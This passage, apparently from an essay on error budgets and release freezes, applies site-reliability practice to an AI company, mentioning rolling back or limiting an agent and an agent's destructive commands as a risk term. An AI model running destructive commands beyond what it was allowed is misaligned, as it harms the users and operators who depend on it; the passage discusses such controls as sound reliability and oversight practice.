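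The cause affects what the developers do next. If their own bug caused the overrun, they have to work on reliability. If another team's service caused it and that team has frozen its own releases to fix the problem, the developers can keep building features. The halt therefore protects users whoever is at fault, and the repair work goes to whoever can do it. Thurgood also requires a review of any single incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, and sends disputes about the calculation to the chief technology officer. He writes that the policy is not meant as a punishment.

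Google (2018) calls a freeze the standard response to a run of bad releases, but adds that it can be seen as a last resort. *Embracing Risk* suggests slowing releases or rolling them back before the budget runs out. An AI company needs such intermediate steps even more, because a freeze keeps out new faults but leaves the version that broke the budget running. The company also has to restore the last version that met its limits or reduce what the agent can do. Blocking every destructive command would remove the whole third term of the formula, but it would also prevent any useful work that depends on those commands.
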